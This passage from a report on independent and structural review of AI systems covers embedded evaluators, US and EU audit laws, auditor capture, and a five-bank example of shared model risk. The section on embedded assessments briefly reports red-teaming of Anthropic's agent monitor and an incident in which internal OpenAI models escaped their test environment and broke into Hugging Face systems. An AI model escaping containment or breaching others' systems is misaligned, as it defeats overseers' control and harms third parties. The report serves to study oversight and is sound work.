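They also advise reviewers to work out for themselves how harm could arise before reading the developer's version. One route they found this way was structural. Staff could rely too much on a model and let their safety work decline, leaving weaknesses that a later model could exploit. As outsiders, they could not check whether this was happening at DeepMind. They note that DeepMind's safety framework, like the plan by Shah and colleagues, leaves out structural risks from several AI systems.

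The team judged its own review worthwhile, and one member, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method it used. Readers can easily check the list of missing information against DeepMind's paper. No one has tested whether reviews of this kind make a company's decisions safer.

### Working inside a developer

Embedded evaluators avoid some of these problems by working inside the company, with access like an employee's. Public inspectors already work on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts at AI companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent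 six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new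 evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though the two had not settled the details of access and reporting when they announced the arrangement.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls well short of the pledge. Evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and can speak to only some of its staff. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because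 a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

That rule about employees matters a lot for structural risk because an employee's account may be the only evidence that her team skipped a check to meet a launch date. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report that it declined, but readers won't learn about the deadline. The agreements focus on training, alignment and internal safeguards, and thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

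Charnock and colleagues propose a somewhat wider scope. Their evaluators would check whether the company's monitors detect harmful behaviour by AI agents and whether staff review the warnings properly, which would cover interactions between people and AI inside the developer. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a route for serious concerns to reach the company's board and eventually the government. But evaluators in a developer's office would not see the nurses' rounds or the graduate tutors' lost hours.

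### What the new laws and pledges cover

Several US states have passed laws on independent review, which Kalkar and colleagues compare as of October 2026. Most of the laws use the idea of an independent verification organisation, an expert body licensed or officially designated to check AI systems against set criteria. The table lists the laws alongside the year's voluntary pledges.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Is structural risk in scope? |
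|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Requires large developers of the most advanced models to have a yearly independent audit | Mostly not; it concerns catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028 | Lets verification organisations earn a state designation; nobody has to use them | Possibly, but nothing requires it |
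| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state | The law specifies no type of risk |
| Anthropic's pledge | First evaluator named; terms under discussion in October 2026 | Offers embedded evaluators access | Only inside the company, if the terms allow it |
| OpenAI's pledge | Four agreements signed in November 2026 | Offers four organisations access for limited pilots | Mostly not |
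| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Six companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Not among the promises that NPR reports |

According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the relevant section of the law, which requires, among other things, publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company whose framework leaves out dependence or shared failure could pass the audit without anyone examining those risks.

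The White House accord is even less specific. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the companies' safety practices. Checking whether a system follows human intentions may not reveal structural risks, because a writing tool can follow its users' intentions perfectly and still make cover letters useless to employers.

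Connecticut's law, HB 5222, may suit deployed systems better. It sets up a pilot in which up to five approved organisations assess AI systems, rather than models alone, against state standards for risk and harm. Participation is voluntary, but companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which encourages them to take part but may also lead them to prefer a lenient assessor.

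Federal law could still change this. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess very large developers every six months, again for catastrophic risk. A separate discussion draft would override some state AI laws. Neither had become law by October.

### The European precedent

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the nearest working precedent for a regular structural review. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duties form a yearly cycle:

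1. The platform assesses systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, such as effects on elections, public health or children. It must consider its recommendation and advertising systems. It must also carry out an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
2. The platform takes reasonable measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the design.
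3. An independent auditor, whom the platform selects and pays, checks whether it has met its obligations. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.
4. The platform publishes the assessment and the audit, with confidential parts removed. The European Commission can investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

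A platform can cause these risks while it works as designed, so the Act covers much of what a structural assessment looks for. The Act also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from platforms to study systemic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform can ask for changes and propose other data. The Act allows for secure environments that restrict what researchers can copy.

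Most of the published evidence on the first rounds consists of critical readings of the reports. After platforms released the first assessments and audits in late 2024, European civil society groups complained that the assessments focused on content posted by users and covered risks from the platforms' own design much less. The groups also found too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked. They campaign for strict enforcement, and the regulator may have seen better evidence than the public reports include. If their criticisms are right, though, a legal duty to examine design doesn't ensure that companies do it well.

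The cycle also examines each platform separately, so two platforms could each report a modest risk and never learn that they harm the same people. The Act partly addresses this with a yearly report in which national regulators and the Commission describe the most prominent and recurrent risks across platforms. No such cycle covers hospital alert software or most hiring tools, although the EU's AI Act imposes other duties on some of them.

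### Capture, cost, secrecy and shallow checks

Companies that choose and pay their reviewers can favour lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

Shopping around can produce a misleading result even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and a company can hire several and publish whichever report it likes. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, then with *k* auditors:

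chance of at least one clean report = 1 − 0.8^*k*

The chance is 20% with one auditor, 49% with three and 67% with five. Requiring companies to register every audit before it starts would remove most of this advantage.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the reviewer. American drug companies have paid fees towards the official review of their products since 1992, but the regulator still decides which drugs to approve. Under the proposal, reviewers also couldn't sell a company they review advice on fixing the problems they find. All four researchers belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they could gain from such a system. However, the argument for separating payment from the choice of reviewer doesn't depend on who makes it.

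A common fund won't prevent reviewers from thinking alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that many evaluators share friends, careers and ideas about AI risk with the people they evaluate. If reviewers all worry about the same catastrophes, five independent auditors could all miss the loss of nurses' skills. Review teams therefore need members from the field where people use the system and from the groups it affects.

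The objection about cost is partly right. One round of the DeepMind review, on a single published document, took about four person-months. If each of the 156 employers in the pymetrics study paid for a review of that size, the reviews would take 624 person-months. One such review of the vendor, followed by two weeks at each employer, would take about 82 person-months. The two weeks would still be necessary, because a review of the vendor can't show what each employer does with a recommendation. Many uses need no outside review. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may warrant one.

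Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before working for a competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions of a report, so that a hospital could learn how a model performs on its wards without seeing how the developer built it. This is harder when the secret is also the evidence of risk. In those cases, Kalkar and colleagues would have a neutral authority decide what the company must share. They would also allow reviewers to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company would gain less by withholding information.

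Shallow checks are the hardest problem, because better rules can't make up for weak methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. A structural assessment is broader still, since it includes staff, contracts and competitors.

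Reviewers can respond by claiming less. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system, in one setting, for stated uses, and have reviewers list what they left out. They would also require only checks that have reliable methods, and add others as the science improves. This makes reviewers less likely to overstate their findings, but it could leave structural risk until last, because the methods for assessing it are among the least tested. Regulators could start with simple measurements, such as how many applicants are rejected by every employer, and require fuller reviews later.

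### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers, so that they can reconsider their own. These experts rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible).

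Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. People affected by AI systems mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them, along with AI users, the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

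Two of the five risks that the experts judged most severe are structural: competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and the concentration of power and wealth. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards can't resolve these risks, which call for competition policy and labour protections. They also warn that companies under competitive pressure could persuade governments to relax the rules, which would weaken the two most responsible groups together.

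The study doesn't settle who should review AI systems. The experts rated who should address a risk, and auditors weren't among the seven types of actor they rated. Each rating combined an actor's duty to act, ability to act and part in causing the harm, so a high score could reflect any of these. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. But the results support giving the duty to fix a problem to developers and governments, rather than to the patients or applicants who report it.

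### Who should do what

A contracted team that knows the field is usually the best choice for reviewing a single deployment, such as the ward or the university's tutoring software, because most of the evidence is on site. Someone other than the system owner should hire the team. If a mistake could do serious or irreversible harm, a licensed organisation assigned by a neutral administrator would be better, once such administrators exist.

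Embedded evaluators are best placed to examine how a developer trains, monitors and uses its own models. They are also the outsiders most likely to notice when the developer has overridden a warning to meet a launch date, provided they can talk to staff freely and publish what they learn. They should not have to vouch for workplaces they have never visited.

Regulators should review failures shared between firms, because the reviewer needs the power to demand comparable records from every firm. A regulator could require hiring vendors to supply outcomes in a form that lets approved researchers link one person's applications without learning who the person is. The researchers could then look for people whom every system rejects, and publish their methods so that others can check the result. Regulators are also best placed to deal with competitive pressure, since they can require every firm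 to keep a safeguard that no firm would keep if its competitors didn't.

Unions, patient groups and other civil society organisations are often well placed to notice a harm that nobody thought to measure. They need a way to submit a complaint that can trigger a review, and a right to a written answer. They can't be expected to prove the cause, because the logs and contracts that would prove it belong to the companies.

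Reviewers shouldn't decide which risks society will accept. Kalkar and colleagues leave that to lawmakers, and treat reviewers' findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. In the example of the invented ward, outside reviewers could establish that emergencies rose after the hospital cut the rounds. If the hospital refused to restore the rounds, the reviewers would have to take the finding to a health regulator with the power to order it to do so.

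## How structural review fits with domain-specific risk assessment

Domain-specific risk assessment looks for known kinds of harm in one field, using that field's own methods. In a hospital, assessors would find out how many patients were harmed, how badly, and which standard of care the hospital had breached. A health regulator would want those answers before ordering the hospital to restore the nurses' rounds, and is unlikely to act on a diagram of a feedback loop alone.

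Domain specialists start with resources that structural reviewers lack, including lists of known harms, scales for grading them, and tests that other specialists accept. Many fields also have thresholds. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes how engineers of safety-critical equipment give each protective function a safety integrity level, a target for how rarely it may fail when needed. They then follow a published standard to meet the target. Regulators recognise such standards, so a failed test can keep a product off the market. Structural reviewers have no comparable agreed limit for dependence on a vendor, and their findings rarely have legal force on their own.

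These tools are harder to apply to AI. Khlaaf points out that engineers can't yet quantify how often a machine-learning model will fail in new ways, which makes it hard to say how much risk is tolerable.

### What a passing result takes for granted

A passing result usually depends on conditions that nobody tested. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives examples in a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Among the misconceptions that it says can weaken oversight of AI are that the environment will remain predictable and that human involvement ensures effective oversight. Domain specialists in any field can make the same mistakes, and structural reviewers can check for them:

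| Assumption | Why specialists make it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | Each organisation tests only its own system | Find out who else uses the same model or data, and compare results on the same cases |
| A person will catch errors | The procedure names a supervisor | Put known errors into the ordinary workload and count how many the supervisor catches |
| The setting is stable | Test data come from the past | Ask what staff, customers and rivals will do differently if the system works, then look for early signs of it |
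| The vendor is replaceable | The contract has a termination clause | Do a day's work with the alternative |

Even if a bank never wants to leave its vendor, it could end up using a different system from the one it tested. The FSB warns that vendors may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice.

### How the two assessments exchange results

There appears to be no published procedure for connecting the two assessments. The following exchange is an untested proposal, built from documents that both teams need anyway:

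1. The teams agree on one description of the system, including its version, purpose, users, supplier and surroundings.
2. They analyse it separately. The domain specialists test for known harms, while the structural reviewers map control, incentives and dependence.
3. The domain specialists list the assumptions behind each passing result. The structural reviewers mark each one as supported, contradicted or unknown, with their evidence. They also hand over the interactions they have found, and the domain specialists grade how severe the resulting harm would be.
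4. The teams settle conflicts between their recommendations or refer them to the person who will accept the residual risk.
5. They write one record of residual risk. Each loss appears once, with every route to it that either team found.

If an assumption is unknown, the result that depends on it should become a conditional pass with an expiry date. If an assumption is contradicted, the domain specialists have to repeat the test under realistic conditions.

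Conflicts can be awkward because both teams may be right. In colonoscopy, structural reviewers might want doctors to do some examinations without the polyp detector to keep up their skills. Domain specialists could object that those patients would be less likely to get a correct result. One compromise would be to hide the detector's output from the doctor but show it to a colleague, who speaks up if the doctor misses something. Where no compromise exists, the field's legal minimum should still apply, and structural findings should only make the conditions stricter.

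A single record also prevents double counting. Two separate reports could each count the same nurse as the backup for a different failure, and nobody would notice that she can't deal with both at once.

### Defining the setting for a general-purpose system

Agreeing on one description is hard when the system is a language model that people can use for almost anything. Khlaaf argues that such a model has too many possible applications for its risks to be evaluated in general. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. She also compares AI with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

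Assessors therefore carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A bank that used one language model both to summarise complaints and to help decide on loans would need two. For each use, they describe the setting under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including those who supply or label data and those whom the system makes decisions about
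- the vector, meaning the part of the system where a hazard could arise or spread, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money or staff

Assessors go through every heading, even those that seem irrelevant, and ask which hazards could arise from combinations of them. They grade each hazard on a four-level severity scale and a five-level frequency scale, propose safeguards, grade it again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data under-represents some groups of patients. She grades this hazard as critical and probable. Another of her examples is the mental distress of people who label hateful material for training, which a test of the finished product would not detect.

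The heading for people is especially useful to structural reviewers because assessors must specify there what a human supervisor is for. Khlaaf adopts a list of nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and providing accountability. If the organisation appointed a supervisor mainly to have someone accountable, domain specialists shouldn't count on her to correct errors.

Khlaaf's paper sets out a position and doesn't report a trial. It doesn't settle how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, which the grading requires. The five headings also describe one deployment at a time, and none covers how many other organisations use the same model. Several banks could therefore each complete the assessment properly and miss a danger they share.

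### Five banks and one model

This example and its figures are invented. Five banks each hold £10 billion of similar corporate bonds and manage them with the same vendor's model. If prices fall by 5%, the model sells £2 billion of the bank's bonds. If the fall reaches 8%, it sells another £2 billion. Every £1 billion sold pushes prices down by a further half a percentage point, so after an initial shock of 5%:

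total price fall (%) = 5 + 0.5 × total sales (£ billion)

Each bank can bear a fall of 10%. Its validators, the specialists who check whether a model is fit for use, simulate the shock. The bank's own sale takes the fall from 5% to 6%, which is well within the limit and too small to set off the second sale. All five banks approve the model. When a real shock comes, all five sell at once:

| Banks using the model | Fall after first sales | Second sales? | Final fall |
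|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | No | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | No | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | Yes | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | Yes | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | Yes | 15% |

The model worked as the validators expected, and selling early would have been sensible for a bank acting alone. If one of the five banks had stopped using the model, prices would still have fallen by 13%, and that bank would have taken that loss on all its bonds.

With the exchange described above, the validators would have had to record their assumption that no other bank would sell for the same reason. The structural reviewers would have marked this as unknown, since a bank can't see its rivals' models. The validators' own figures for the loss limit and the effect of sales on prices would then have shown that the pass holds only if no more than two such banks use the model. To check this, the bank would have to ask the vendor or a regulator.

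The vendor could make the model sell at different times for different customers, but whoever sold last would get the worst price, so no bank would volunteer to go last. A regulator could require all the banks to stagger their sales. The example exaggerates the danger by leaving out buyers, who often step in when prices fall, but it also leaves out other investors, who might join the selling.

### What financial authorities know and what they lack

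The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how firms' collective behaviour can put the financial system at risk even when supervisors manage each firm's risks well. AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis. A weakness in a widely used model could cause many lenders to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Firms that rely on a few AI providers could all be in trouble if one failed and they couldn't switch quickly. In a 2024 survey, about half of responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on each firm's own validation.

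So far this is mostly a concern about the future. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank's deputy governor reported no evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system (Breeden, 2026). But she expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might herd and whether giving them different objectives could prevent it.

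Financial authorities have little data on whether AI makes markets move together. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes an early 2025 survey of the board's members, which received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected data on this question. Fewer than half gathered monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. No direct measure of how AI models interact in markets was available, nor were results from stress tests. There was also little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlation affects markets, but this is weak reassurance when so little is measured.

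The FSB suggests proxies, such as counting how many firms use each popular model. Even this is difficult, because some firms describe a vendor's model that they have modified as "internally developed", while others call it third-party. If three of the five invented banks called the shared model internally developed, a regulator would count only two users and conclude that the market was safe.

A count would also miss firms that fail together for other reasons. The Bank of England runs a consortium of AI practitioners and experts. Some members believe that shared dependencies, speed and autonomy can cause correlated failures even between firms with different models, according to the February *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The June minutes report that a group within the consortium later examined how such dependencies could create common points of failure. These are members'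 opinions, not findings by the Bank.

Outages may provide better evidence. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors rely on the same tool for its absence to be visible in the market, but it doesn't show that the tool makes them trade in the same direction.

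UK law addresses part of the problem by letting the Treasury designate suppliers as critical third parties, which puts their services to financial firms under regulators' oversight. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Treasury had designated nobody by April 2026, and that the chair of the parliamentary committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister said she expected the first decisions that year. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient, in a letter mainly about cyber risk from advanced AI (summarized in FSB, 2026). But the British regime deals with suppliers that fail or suffer disruption, whereas the vendor's model in the invented case ran without interruption.

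### Frontier developers' domains

Developers of the most capable models also organise their safety frameworks by domain. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A minority add other areas, such as unlawful discrimination at scale, and in 2025 several added sections on harmful manipulation or misalignment. Some other classifications are broader, such as the one in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which includes structural risks.

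The narrow focus makes sense because the potential harm is enormous, and biologists can specify what a model would have to do to help somebody make a weapon, then test whether it can. But these tests also rest on assumptions, and a structural reviewer could ask about three of them.

Some frameworks leave a buffer between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability that would be dangerous. The buffer is too small if capabilities grow past it before the next test, and competition can speed up that growth. A developer may also promise safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but might weaken them if a rival releases a similar model without any. A plan to withdraw a dangerous model depends on customers being able to manage without it. If hospitals depended on the model, withdrawing it could itself cause harm, and the developer would be under pressure to leave it running.

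A developer doesn't have to assess every structural risk itself, but it should explain why it leaves any out. Stelling and colleagues made such explanations one of their rating criteria. They gave one framework 10% on this criterion because it called for considering speculative risks but didn't justify excluding loss of control or the automation of AI research.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law requires some of this work but divides it between developers and deployers. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to manage risks throughout the system's life. They must, among other things, identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate those risks under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

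Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed drafts of the law and described Article 9 as a backup. It requires providers to find and reduce the risks that the drafters assumed would remain after providers had met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Schuett lists structural risks among those that AI can cause or worsen. However, the final Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. It may therefore exclude risks that only a change in a hospital's staffing or a competitor's behaviour would reduce.

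Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how the system fits into their processes, how long and how often they will use it, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. This is closer to a structural assessment because it starts from the deployer's work. But most private employers are exempt, even though some of the best evidence that one vendor's systems can reject the same people repeatedly comes from hiring. Neither article would apply to the five banks, since trading bonds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

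An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Any structural assessment before those dates will be voluntary.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Providers that follow its safety chapter must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole, so they can examine some structural risks. But they need not cover them all, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the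 most advanced models. Half a country's employers could depend on a less advanced model without this counting as a systemic risk under the Act.

### One review or two

An organisation can do the structural assessment first, do the domain assessment first, or merge them. No published study appears to compare the three, so the table rests on reasoning:

| Arrangement | When it suits | Cost | Main danger |
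|---|---|---|---|
| Structural first | Before the organisation has chosen a design or vendor | Reviewers must update their findings when the design changes | Time spent on interactions that turn out to be harmless |
| Domain first | When the system is already in use, or the law requires the domain test | Specialists may have to repeat tests whose assumptions prove false | Managers treat the pass as permission to launch |
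| One merged review | When the stakes are low and the team is small | Little coordination, but the team needs both kinds of expertise | Structural questions get too little time |

Managers may object that a separate structural review duplicates work, which is true if the two teams never speak to each other. Suppose that describing a system takes 10 person-days, the domain analysis 30 and the structural analysis 20. Two unconnected reviews would take 70 person-days, because both teams would describe the system. If the teams shared one description and spent five person-days exchanging results, the total would be 65. A merged review would take 60 if it included all the same analysis. Merging therefore saves only five person-days over two connected reviews, and any larger saving would probably have to come from doing less analysis.

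In a merged review, the structural analysis is the part most likely to disappear, since it has no pass mark and usually no law requires it. Financial supervision offers indirect evidence. Many authorities collect information about AI through broader programmes, such as those on suppliers or operational incidents, and the FSB found that it can be hard to pick out AI-specific vulnerabilities in the results. Authorities it interviewed still preferred technology-neutral rules, and expected to be able to identify AI-specific vulnerabilities while keeping them. This evidence concerns data collection, so it can only suggest what would happen in a merged review.

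Organisations will often be tempted to merge the two reviews, partly because Article 9 lets providers combine its requirements with risk management that other EU laws require. An organisation that merges them should make one named person responsible for the structural questions and give those questions their own section of the record. Anyone who approves the system while an assumption is marked "unknown" should have to write down why they accept it. If a system could harm many people at once, keeping two separate but connected reviews is worth the extra days.
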